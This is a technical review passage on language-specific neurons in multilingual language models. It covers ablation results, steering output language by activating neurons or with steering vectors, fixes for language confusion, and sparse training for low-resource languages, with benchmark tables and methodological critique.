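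Mathematics also gave an unexpected result in the study by Armstrong and colleagues. They tested their three models on 150 English word problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark. The changes below are in percentage points relative to the random set:

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.3 | −13.3 | −2.0 |
| Code | −17.3 | −24.0 | −16.0 |
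| Spanish | −4.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| Chinese | −1.3 | −10.0 | +0.7 |

Removing the code neurons does the most damage, even though the problems are in English. In Qwen and Mistral, removing the English neurons has little effect. The neurons that respond most to English encyclopaedia text are therefore not necessarily the ones a model needs for every task in English.

With only 150 problems, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences are weak evidence of a real effect. Removing random neurons even appeared to improve Qwen's accuracy, from 30.7% to 36.0%. The paper suggests that Llama lost 10 points without its Chinese neurons because its Chinese training text included more mathematics. This is doubtful because Qwen was probably trained on much more Chinese mathematics and lost only 1.3 points.

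The results most at odds with LAPE come from CRANE, the method that Le and Li use to select neurons by their estimated contribution to the output. They set neurons in LLaMA-2 7B to zero and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
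| LAPE, English | 45.8% | 33.5% | 37.1% |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| CRANE, English | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random, for English | 42.5% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Random, for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

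Removing LAPE's neurons hardly changes these scores. In all nine comparisons, it does less harm than removing the random set for the same language. The increase from 37.2% to 38.3% in Vietnamese is ten more correct answers out of 900, which could easily be chance.

Removing CRANE's Vietnamese neurons reduces Vietnamese accuracy to about chance, but also lowers English accuracy by 10.6 points. The English neurons are no more specific, since removing them lowers Vietnamese accuracy by 8.7 points relative to removing the random set, slightly more than the 7.7-point drop in English. For Chinese, removing CRANE's neurons does less damage than removing the random set. Across all three languages, removing a language's neurons lowers accuracy in that language by an average of 6.6 points relative to the random set, and in the other two by an average of 4.9.

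Le and Li summarise each row with a score called LangSpec-F1. It combines two quantities:

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \max_{m \ne \ell} \Delta_m}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $\Delta_\ell$ is the drop in the target language's score, $\Delta_m$ is the drop in another language's score, and $S_\ell$ is the target language's original score. An increase counts as a drop of zero. *P* is high if the target language's score drops more than any other language's, and *R* is high if it drops by a large share of its original value. For the Vietnamese neurons, *P* is 0.58, *R* is 0.40 and the final score is 0.47.

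The score does not subtract the damage from switching off random neurons, so a random set can score well. On open-ended questions, the random set for English scores 0.44, not far below the 0.53 for CRANE's English neurons. On multiple-choice questions, the random set for Chinese scores 0.15, higher than the 0.08 for CRANE's Chinese neurons.

CRANE's best evidence for specificity comes from the chat version of the same model. When Le and Li removed the Vietnamese neurons they had identified in the base model, the chat model's accuracy fell by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. They did not report a random baseline for the chat model, but the difference between languages is much clearer than in the base model.

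### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict between LAPE and CRANE comes from the tests. A multiple-choice score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the log-probabilities of four Vietnamese answers are −10, −12, −13 and −14, and an ablation lowers each by 3. The model is now much worse at predicting Vietnamese text, but it still chooses the first answer.

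Experiments in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* fit this explanation. Replacing the activations of LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss on Japanese text by 2.17 nats. Accuracy fell by only 6.2 points on Japanese Belebele questions, but by 23.6 points on MGSM, a maths test where the model writes out its reasoning. Across the five languages in both tests, removing LAPE neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on Belebele and 7.0 on MGSM.

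These experiments also show that LAPE neurons can affect multiple-choice answers. Across seven languages, the ablations changed 392 correct Belebele answers to wrong ones and 219 wrong answers to correct ones, a difference too large to be chance. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points in Vietnamese, where Le and Li saw a slight improvement. These experiments used a newer model and replaced the neurons' activations with an average over other languages rather than zero, and either change could explain the different result. LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy also had less room to fall, since it started only 12 points above chance in Vietnamese.

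The number of neurons removed also differs between studies. Armstrong and colleagues remove 2% of all neurons for each language, whereas LAPE assigns Vietnamese only 836 neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, about 0.24%. Armstrong and colleagues present their larger effects as a sign that their method finds more important neurons, but some of the difference must come from removing more neurons. Their largest effect, on Chinese in Mistral, comes to about 0.0009 nats per neuron. Setting LAPE's Japanese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to zero does about twice as much damage per neuron. Le and Li say their LAPE, CRANE and random sets are the same size but do not report that size.

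The choice of test cannot explain every disagreement. Le and Li also had a judge score answers to open-ended questions, following Tang and colleagues' procedure. Removing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons raised the score for Vietnamese answers from 7.01 to 7.30 in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, whereas in Tang and colleagues' test of the 70B base model the score fell from 3.70 to 2.74. Model size, chat training or noise in the judging could explain the difference. Le and Li also did not measure text prediction, so their LAPE ablation may have damaged the model's Vietnamese in a way that their tests did not detect.

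## Can the neurons change the language a model writes in?

Researchers switch off a language's neurons to test whether a model needs them, and force them on to see whether the model starts writing in that language. It often does, but the result depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the language.

### Ways to force a neuron

All the methods act while the model generates text and leave its weights unchanged. They differ in what they do to the neurons of the target language and whether they also suppress those of the source language, the one the model would otherwise write in:

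| Study | Target-language neurons | Source-language neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | Fix at the median for target-language texts | No change |
| Tang and colleagues | Raise to the average for the target language | No change, or set to zero |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Add the average for the target language | Multiply by zero |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | Fix at the average for the target language | Fix at the average over other languages |

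Suppose a neuron averages 0.8 on German text, and its value is −0.1 on an English word and 0.8 on a German one. Setting the neuron to its German average gives 0.8 for both words, while adding the average gives 0.7 and 1.6. Gurgurov's group prefers addition because it preserves the differences between tokens. But once the model is writing German, its German neurons are already active, so addition pushes them to about twice their usual value.

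In gated models, setting the gate value does not fully determine what a neuron adds to the residual stream, because the second input still varies from token to token.

### Starting from an empty prompt

Kojima and colleagues gave each model only the marker that begins a text and sampled 100 texts for each of six languages. An automatic language identifier, FastText, then checked whether each text was in the target language. The table gives the average success rates:

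| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 units | Bottom 1,000 units | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

Llama-2 writes in English 83% of the time without intervention, which accounts for most of its starting figure. Intervention raises the average for the other five languages from 0.8% to 25%, with results ranging from 7% for French to 50% for Chinese.

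Two differences probably contribute to Llama-2's weak response. English makes up about 90% of its training data, so the intervention has to overcome a much stronger tendency to write in English. The 2,000 units are also only 0.15% of all units in Llama-2, compared with 0.9% in XGLM-564M and 0.45% in BLOOM-1.7B.

The effect also depends on the prompt. In a second experiment, the models had to translate English sentences into "a target language" that the prompt did not name. This time the intervention had the largest effect on Llama-2 7B, where it raised the average share of output in the intended language from 1% to 67%. The share rose to 20% in BLOOM-1.7B and 8% in XGLM-564M, both from zero. Llama-2's neurons therefore have a large effect when the prompt already requires a language other than English. The two smaller models often failed at the task. With its German neurons fixed, XGLM tended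 to write the word "Deutsch" instead of a translation.

Fixing both groups of units works better on average because they carry different signals. The top units become more active on text in the target language, while the bottom units become less active. For Chinese, fixing the top units supplies a signal for the language, and fixing the bottom units at their low Chinese values removes signals that normally accompany other languages. In BLOOM, fixing the top units alone produced Chinese in 1% of texts, compared with 89% for the bottom units. For German, the top units produced the language in 60% of texts and the bottom units in none. Fixing both groups also changes twice as many units, which may explain some of the advantage, but it can't explain why the two groups differ, since they are the same size.

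Text in the right language can still be poor. One of XGLM's "Spanish" outputs was a list of South American countries, with several repeated. When Kojima and colleagues fixed the activations of more neurons, success generally improved up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, then fell as the sentences broke down.

### Repairing replies in the wrong language

LLaMA-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this in the 70B model by raising the neurons of the question's language to their average activation. They used the same open-ended questions and GPT-4 scoring, from 1 to 10, as in their ablation tests:

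| Language | Replies in the right language, before | After | Quality, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87% | 99% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| French | 73% | 90% | 4.19 | 4.35 |
| Spanish | 81% | 93% | 3.51 | 4.02 |
| Vietnamese | 60% | 97% | 3.70 | 3.57 |
| Indonesian | 40% | 99% | 4.16 | 4.28 |
| Japanese | 79% | 100% | 2.86 | 2.91 |

The improvement in language is large and consistent. Tang and colleagues also call the gain in quality remarkable, but it averages only 0.16 points. Switching off random neurons in the same test changed scores by up to 0.26 points, so only the Spanish gain is clearly larger than the noise, and the Vietnamese loss of 0.13 may be noise. Still, the intervention did no obvious harm to quality.

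Later work calls this problem language confusion, which can affect whole replies or single lines or words. In 2024, Kelly Marchisio and colleagues introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark to measure it in 15 languages. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025), Nie, Schmid and Schütze used the part of the benchmark where the question and the expected answer are in the same language. An instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B wrote only 40% of lines in the right language on average, with 77% for Spanish and 15% for Vietnamese.

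The confusion point is the first token in an unintended language. Replacing the token at each such point with the one that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced raised line accuracy from 40% to 73%. Much of the confusion thus depends on a few early tokens, after which the model tends to continue in whatever language it has started.

To find the neurons responsible, Nie and colleagues scored how much each one raises the probability of the wrong token *w*:

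$$\mathrm{Imp}_j = \ln p(w \mid h + a_j v_j) - \ln p(w \mid h)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream before the feed-forward block adds its output. The most important neurons were in the final layers. The score is somewhat biased towards this result, because it is computed from the prediction at the neuron's own layer and assigns low values to early neurons that affect the prediction through later ones.

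They then set 100 neurons to zero, choosing them in three ways. Zeroing the neurons that most often ranked among the important ones made no difference, leaving average accuracy in 14 languages other than English at 36%. Zeroing those with the highest total importance raised it to 67%, and zeroing those whose importance fell most in the multilingual-tuned version of the model raised it to 78%. With this last method, accuracy rose from 28% to 89% in Russian and from 16% to 83% in Hindi, but only from 24% to 40% in Korean.

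The multilingually tuned model averages 98%, and the edited model comes within five points of it in only three of the 14 languages. These figures do not support Nie and colleagues' claim that editing matches multilingual tuning in most languages. Selecting the best neurons also requires the tuned model, so anyone who wants fewer errors could usually just use that model. One argument for editing is that it avoided the stray HTML tags the tuned model sometimes added. The edit had little effect on other tasks, lowering accuracy on XNLI, a test of logical relations between sentences, from 46.4% to 44.9%.

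Tang's repair activates neurons for the wanted language, while Nie's suppresses neurons that promote the unwanted one. Nie's 100 neurons are not language-specific in LAPE's sense, because Nie selects them without comparing their activity across languages.

Other remedies do not require finding neurons. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) adds a filter that blocks tokens in the wrong language during generation. *TLPO* (2026) trains the model at the level of single tokens, because penalising a whole reply can also discourage the correct information in it.

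### Language arithmetics

Gurgurov and colleagues use the name "language arithmetics" for adding the target language's average activations and multiplying the source language's by zero. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages. The model received a question in one language and had to answer in another without being told to. The table shows success rates when they used the lowest 1% and the lowest 5% of neurons by LAPE:

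| Change to target-language neurons | Target only, 1% | Target only, 5% | Source also set to zero, 1% | Source also set to zero, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the average | 30.5% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 55.4% |
| Replace with the average | 23.1% | 32.8% | 35.7% | 42.8% |
| Add the difference from other languages' average | 28.5% | 37.5% | 40.5% | 51.2% |

Suppressing the source language helps by 10 to 14 points in every case. This makes sense because the question keeps activating the source language's neurons. Addition beats replacement throughout but is only slightly better than adding a difference.

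Success was highest for languages with a lot of training data, including Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and was inconsistent for the others. The figures for individual pairs of languages are rough because each is based on only six questions. Short answers are also hard to classify by language because some words are shared. For example, "blue" is *blå* in Danish, Norwegian and Swedish.

The same group looked at what happens when the model loses its preferred languages. They asked 70 questions in English and suppressed one language after another:

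- With English suppressed, Llama-3.1-8B answered a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian.
- With French suppressed as well, it shifted mainly to Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic.
- With Spanish, Italian and Portuguese also suppressed, it used more Russian, Arabic and Chinese.
- After they added German, Russian and Arabic to the list, it turned to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese.

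Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French throughout. Gurgurov and colleagues see this as evidence of an internal order of fallback languages. However, setting the neurons to zero did not produce the effect. The researchers had to set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, far below the activation function's minimum of about −0.28, so the neurons pushed the residual stream in one direction much harder than they can in normal use. The order of languages may partly reflect which ones lie in that direction, rather than which ones the model would use if its English neurons were just inactive.

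### Comparison with steering vectors and prompts

Adding a steering vector changes the residual stream directly, without selecting neurons. The simplest kind, often called DiffMean, is the average residual-stream vector for text in one language minus the average for text in another. Researchers add it at one layer while the model writes.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares this method with LAPE neurons and ordinary prompts. The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. For each target language, the model receives the questions in all 32 languages and should answer in the target. FastText measures *F*, the share of answers in the right language, and another language model scores *R*, how relevant and coherent the answers are. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low:

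$$S = \frac{2FR}{F + R}$$

The prompts simply added an instruction such as "Respond in German" to the question. The scores, in percent, are:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: *F* | *R* | *S* | Aya-Expanse-8B: *F* | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 92.1 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| Prompt in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 94.7 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
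| Prompt in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 88.9 |

(The overall score for Llama combines the two averages, while the one for Aya averages the scores of the 32 languages, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.)

DiffMean outperforms every other method only in Llama, although the paper's abstract says it does so consistently. In Aya, a model built for multilingual use, both kinds of prompt do better than any form of steering, and LAPE neurons slightly outperform DiffMean. Steering seems most useful when a model does not follow language instructions well. Llama followed the instruction to respond in English only 4% of the time, whereas activating its English neurons worked 99.5% of the time. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each steering method but used fixed wording for the prompts.

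The averages hide steering failures in languages with little training data. Across Tibetan, Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese and Swahili, Llama's average score is 27 with LAPE neurons and 30 with DiffMean, but 66 with the English prompt. The model can evidently write most of these languages to some extent, so its limited ability doesn't fully explain why steering fails. Steering may also fail because the average activations are poor estimates of the model's activations when it writes the language well.

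Danish is also an exception, even though it has far more training data. LAPE neurons score only 54 on it, compared with 90 for DiffMean. Danish shares many of its neurons with Swedish and Norwegian, so activating them may often produce one of those languages instead.

Stronger steering can damage the answers. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) took the direction that best separates two languages in the residual stream and added it at a single layer. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 answered 92% of 200 multiple-choice science questions in English correctly. When a prompt asked for Chinese, the model reasoned in Chinese in 70.5% of answers, and its accuracy was 85.5%. With moderate steering, it used Chinese in 98% of answers and its accuracy was 80.5%, with most of the loss coming from answers in an invalid format. With strong steering, it always used Chinese but gave no valid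 answers.

### Into English and out of it

Models are easier to push into English than out of it. Srivastav pushed models at a range of layers and strengths, and counted how many outputs were in the intended language without heavy repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, 36.5% of outputs met this standard when the push was from Chinese to English, and 13.7% when it was from English to Chinese. All six models tested in both directions showed the same asymmetry.

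Part of the gap may come from the measurement. For Chinese and English, Srivastav counted Chinese characters, so any output without them was classed as English, even nonsense in Latin letters. But the asymmetry also appeared between English and Spanish, where he used a language classifier. There was no consistent asymmetry between Chinese and Spanish, so the advantage seems specific to English.

Experiments on single neurons give a possible reason. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* divided the English neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by whether their average gate value on English is positive or negative, and used each group to steer between English and six other languages:

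| English neurons used | Success into English | Success out of English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE (61) | 97% | 1% |
| Overlap method, positive on English (68) | 96% | 15% |
| Overlap method, negative on English (all) | 71% | 75% |
| Overlap method, negative on English (top 68) | 43% | 76% |

Replacing the negative neurons' English values with their average for other languages turns many of them on, which pushes the model away from English. Suppressing the positive neurons only removes a signal that may be unnecessary. LAPE misses the negative neurons, so the set it finds works well for steering a model toward a language but not away from it.

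Another test in the same paper suppressed the source language's neurons while activating the target's. With LAPE neurons, the same model wrote in the target language 99.8% of the time, so the 1% figure is not a general limit on LAPE. The overlap method had the same success rate, but ablating its neurons had done much more damage per neuron than ablating LAPE's. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence of which method finds the neurons a model relies on.

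### What success at steering shows

The 61 LAPE neurons for English are sufficient but not necessary for Llama-3.1-8B to write in English. Activating them switches the model to English 97% of the time, but ablating them raises the loss on English text by only 0.004 nats.

Residual-stream steering gives similar results. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding Srivastav's direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. But removing the direction at any early or middle layer left the share of Chinese close to its original 89%. Removing it at the last layer reduced the share to 18%. Srivastav interprets this drop as a fallback to English, not as proof that the model needs this one direction.

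Neuron steering and steering vectors are also less independent than they look. In the older form of the feed-forward block, adding a constant $m_j$ to each selected neuron changes the block's output as follows:

$$\sum_j (a_j + m_j)\,v_j = \sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The last term is the same for every token, so the intervention adds a steering vector built from the neurons' output vectors. In a gated block, the second input scales each $m_j$, so the added vector varies from token to token. In both cases, if the intervention works, it shows that the selected neurons can together move the residual stream towards a language, though other parts of the model might normally do this.

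The prompt also influences the output language and can outweigh the neurons. When Kojima and colleagues told Llama-2 7B to translate into German, fixing the Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons changed the output language at most 3% of the time. Fixing the same neurons had worked in 58% to 77% of cases when the prompt left the language open. The exception was that fixing the Chinese neurons made the model write Chinese 96% of the time when the prompt asked for Japanese. Fixing neurons for the language that the prompt already named made translations worse. With German, BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, fell from 32.8 to 24.4.

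*Neural FOXP2* (2026) similarly distinguishes a neuron's selectivity for a language from a model's "defaultness", which is its initial commitment to a language before the content of the answer dominates. LAPE measures only selectivity, so it cannot show which neurons contribute to defaultness.

Tang and colleagues suspected that their model answered in English because the neurons for the question's language were inactive. Their fix would work whether or not this was true, so its success doesn't confirm the explanation. A better test would measure the activity of the Indonesian neurons just before the model starts an answer, and compare cases where it answers in Indonesian with cases where it mistakenly answers in English. If the neurons are less active before the mistakes, researchers could raise their activity only to the level seen before correct answers and check whether that prevents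 the switch to English.

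## Does training or amplifying them help low-resource languages?

Language models work less well in languages with little training text. If a model relied on a small set of neurons to process such a language, developers could improve its performance in that language with little compute, either by training only those neurons' weights or by raising their activations while the model runs. Performance in other languages would be largely unaffected.

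A model can get better at a language by writing in it when it should, predicting text in it more accurately, or solving more tasks posed in it. Raising the activations of a language's neurons usually shifts a model towards that language. Training those neurons on text in the language improves prediction and translation. There is much less evidence that either approach makes a model better at answering questions or reasoning in the language.

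### Training on text in the language

Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B on Wikipedia articles and updated only the neurons selected by PLND, about 0.1% of the model's weights. With 400 articles per language, average scores in German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 2.3 points on summarisation, 3.4 on maths, 4.3 on general knowledge and 4.4 on reading comprehension. They then repeated the experiment in four languages where the model was weaker. These are averages over the same four tests:

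| Neurons trained | English | Vietnamese | Thai | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 32.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 15.1 |
| Random, same number | 40.8 | 32.7 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 15.1 |
| Selected by PLND | 44.6 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

Training random neurons did nothing, so the choice of neurons mattered. But English improved by an average of 3.5 points across the four trained models, more than any of the four target languages, although the training text contained no English. This suggests that the trained neurons were not specific to one language, although Zhao and colleagues see it as a sign that each language has its own neurons. Training neurons that only Thai uses should not help with English. PLND does not compare languages, so it probably picked neurons that matter in all of them.

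Models trained on 800 articles did worse than those trained on 400, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia.

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues ran a much larger test, with up to 100 million tokens of web text per language. They studied Afrikaans, Estonian, Georgian, Icelandic, Latvian, Lithuanian, Macedonian, Maltese, Nepali, Slovak, Slovenian and Welsh. They used LAPE to select the neurons with the lowest 5% of scores, instead of the usual 1%, and assigned each neuron to every language in which it fired often enough.

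Training updated only the weights that determine each selected neuron's activation and the vector it adds to the residual stream, which total 12,288 per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. The sets ranged from 1,150 neurons for Georgian (0.18% of the model's weights) to 6,020 for Welsh (0.92%).

They compared this with training the whole model, training an equal number of random neurons, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

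$$W' = W + BA$$

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the 12 languages. Translation scores are BLEU and the rest are accuracy in percent. OPUS, like FLORES, is a collection of translated sentences, and SIB-200 is a test of classifying sentences by topic.

| Test | Original | Whole model | LoRA | Random neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES, into English | 28.8 | 11.4 | 28.0 | 31.0 | 31.4 |
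| FLORES, from English | 11.6 | 9.3 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 16.6 |
| OPUS, into English | 19.6 | 10.7 | 22.7 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| OPUS, from English | 13.3 | 7.7 | 16.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 66.5 | 21.2 | 56.6 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| SIB-200 (topics) | 40.9 | 11.2 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 44.9 |
| General ability, six tests | 63.1 | 25.5 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 63.0 |

Training the selected neurons improved translation by an average of 4.0 points, compared with 3.7 for random neurons. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from training on text in the language rather than from the choice of neurons.

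On the other tests, training random neurons lowered reading comprehension by 6.7 points and general ability by 4.3. Training the selected neurons left both about the same, with reading comprehension in the 12 languages rising by only 0.3 points. The main benefit of selection here is that the model learns the language without losing existing skills. Topic classification was the only test that clearly improved with the selected neurons but not with random ones.

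This protection may not come from the neurons' link to a language. The random neurons were spread evenly across layers, whereas most of the selected ones were in the upper layers, and training neurons in the early and middle layers may do more harm. A fairer control would use random neurons from the same layers, or neurons selected for a different language.

The selected neurons may also respond to more than the language they are labeled with, because LAPE compared only the 12 languages with one another. English was not among them, so a neuron that fires on Afrikaans, Dutch and English could count as an Afrikaans neuron. Macedonian was the only language in Cyrillic and Nepali the only one in Devanagari, so the neurons selected for them could include some that respond to the script rather than the language.

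The collapse after training the whole model is also weak evidence for the method, because the fully trained model had probably stopped giving valid answers. It scored below chance on several tests, including 35% on PIQA, where guessing between the two choices would score about 50%. Even so, it sometimes predicted the target language better than a model with only the selected neurons trained. IA³, which only rescales activations and trains about 0.006% as many weights as the model has, preserved general ability as well as training the selected neurons did, but barely improved performance in the target languages.

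Results varied widely between languages and models. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the average score rose in all 12 languages, with gains ranging from 2.1 points for Slovak to 21.5 for Maltese. In Mistral-Nemo, Maltese gained 17.7 points, but Slovenian lost 2.4 and Nepali lost 1.8. Languages with less text available tended to gain more, presumably because the models had learned less about them.

Responding to Zhao's finding that gains level off, Gurgurov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on between 50 and 200 million tokens in seven languages. Performance kept improving with more data in five of the languages but got worse in Lithuanian and Maltese. Gains from neuron training therefore do not always level off as early as they did in Zhao's experiment, though a small set of neurons may still run out of capacity.

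Two studies apply a similar idea to experts, the sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens. *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026), the more direct test, selects experts for a low-resource language based on which ones a related high-resource language uses. After training on about 300 million tokens per language, models with selected experts scored 78.7% on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, compared with 73.8% for models with random experts. Choosing the right components can therefore help a model learn grammar, though each expert contains many neurons.

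*NeuronMoE* used neuron counts to allocate experts when extending Llama-3.2-3B to Greek, Turkish and Hungarian. It needed about 40% fewer parameters than an earlier method but performed no better.

### Training on tasks

The best-known negative result comes from *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether these neurons could help Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B apply a skill learned in English to another language. The models were tested on XNLI, which covers logical relations between sentences, and XQuAD, in which the model finds the answer to a question in a passage.

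They selected neurons with LAPE and with a variant called Activation Probability 90p, which replaces LAPE's threshold of zero with a 90th percentile. The variant was meant to avoid LAPE's dependence on the choice of languages, but it does so by not comparing languages at all. Its published formula also can't distinguish neurons, because it counts how often a neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile in a language, which is 10% of the time for every neuron. They presumably took the percentile over many neurons instead. The two methods selected largely different sets of neurons.

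To train only the selected neurons, Mondal's group multiplied the LoRA update by a mask *M*, which is 1 for weights that belong to those neurons and 0 elsewhere:

$$W' = W + M \otimes (BA)$$

They trained on 100,000 English XNLI examples and tested in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. Accuracy in Llama 3.1, with neurons selected by LAPE, was almost the same whichever neurons they trained:

| Neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
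|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.2% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Test language | 80.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Both | 80.1% | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| Random, 10 per layer | 80.1% | 74.8% | 69.8% |

In every row, they also trained the attention layers and the final classifier. Those parts were apparently enough to learn the task, so the neurons added little.

Gurgurov and colleagues object that Mondal's group covered only three high-resource languages and trained adapters instead of the neurons' own weights. The first objection is debatable, since the group tested four languages, including Urdu, with three per task, and chose them because models did relatively badly in them.

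A bigger difference is that Mondal's group used no training text in the target language. The training signal for a neuron's output vector is proportional to the neuron's activation. LAPE selects Vietnamese neurons partly because they rarely fire on other languages, so training on English examples can change their output vectors very little. Mondal's group also used a learning rate a hundredth of the one Gurgurov's group used, so the weights may hardly have changed. The experiment is good evidence that training a language's neurons on English task data does not improve performance in that language, but it provides little evidence about training them on the language itself.

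In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained neurons on task data that did include the target language, Korean. The data were maths solutions that contain and correct a mistake, with reasoning that starts in English, mixes the two languages and ends in Korean. They used PLND to find Korean neurons and trained 100 of them, all in the early layers.

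Neuron training raised accuracy on Korean grade-school maths from 57.5% to 74.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 66.4% to 79.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, without reducing performance on general English tasks. Most of these gains come from the data, since further pretraining of the whole Llama model on the same examples reached 74.5%, and LoRA reached 69.1%. Neuron training had a clearer advantage on a test of correcting mistakes in Korean, where Qwen scored 55.4%, compared with 49.8% after further pretraining.

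Kim and colleagues did not compare training the Korean neurons with training 100 random early neurons, so the result does not show that training Korean neurons works better than training others. They say the neurons help the model connect Korean input to reasoning it can already do in English, and that the method does not directly improve Korean fluency. It may therefore help least in languages the model barely understands.

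In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) did include random controls, but they trained attention heads instead of neurons. They identified the heads that Llama-3.2-1B uses to judge sentiment in Indonesian, then trained those heads on 25 to 100 examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau. Training random heads, or the heads least relevant to the task, sometimes produced the same accuracy in the new language as training the relevant ones. Training the relevant heads better preserved performance in Indonesian and on related tasks. This resembles the sparse-training result for translation, in that many parts of a model can learn something new and careful selection mainly limits what the model forgets.

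### Amplifying without training

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, tested amplification in 18 languages, including Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili. They used LAPE neurons in two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs-v3, a family built for Southeast Asian languages.

They compared four ways to set a neuron's new activation. Two use a fixed value from earlier text in the target language, either the highest or the median of the neuron's average activations per sentence. The other two take the neuron's highest activation in the current sentence and either replace all its activations with that value or add the value to each of them. The fixed values worked better, probably because a Tamil neuron may have no high activation to copy while the model is reading Indonesian.

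To measure the effect, Rahmanisa and colleagues gave the models unfinished factual sentences in one language, *k*, and compared the probability of the correct answer in that language with its translation in the target language, *l*:

$$\delta = \ln p(\text{answer in } l) - \ln p(\text{answer in } k)$$

The score is the share of sentences for which the intervention increases δ. The highest sentence average scored 92% and the median scored 91%, which is not a significant difference.

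This test is lenient because any increase counts, however small, so a model can score 100% and still answer in the original language. An intervention that moved probabilities at random would score about 50%, which is roughly what Qwen and Gemma scored when pushed from Indonesian to Malay. Setting English neurons to zero, which is supposed to switch them off, moved the models from Indonesian *towards* English in 84% to 100% of cases. Zero may be higher than these neurons' usual value on Indonesian text, in which case the intervention partly switched them on.

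Translation gives a better picture of what the models actually write. Rahmanisa's group asked for translations from English, with prompts that either named the target language or just said "the target language". These are BLEU scores for SeaLLMs-v3 7B before and after amplification with the highest sentence average:

| Target language | Named, before | Named, after | Not named, before | Not named, after |
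|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Haitian Creole | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Estonian | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Quechua | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

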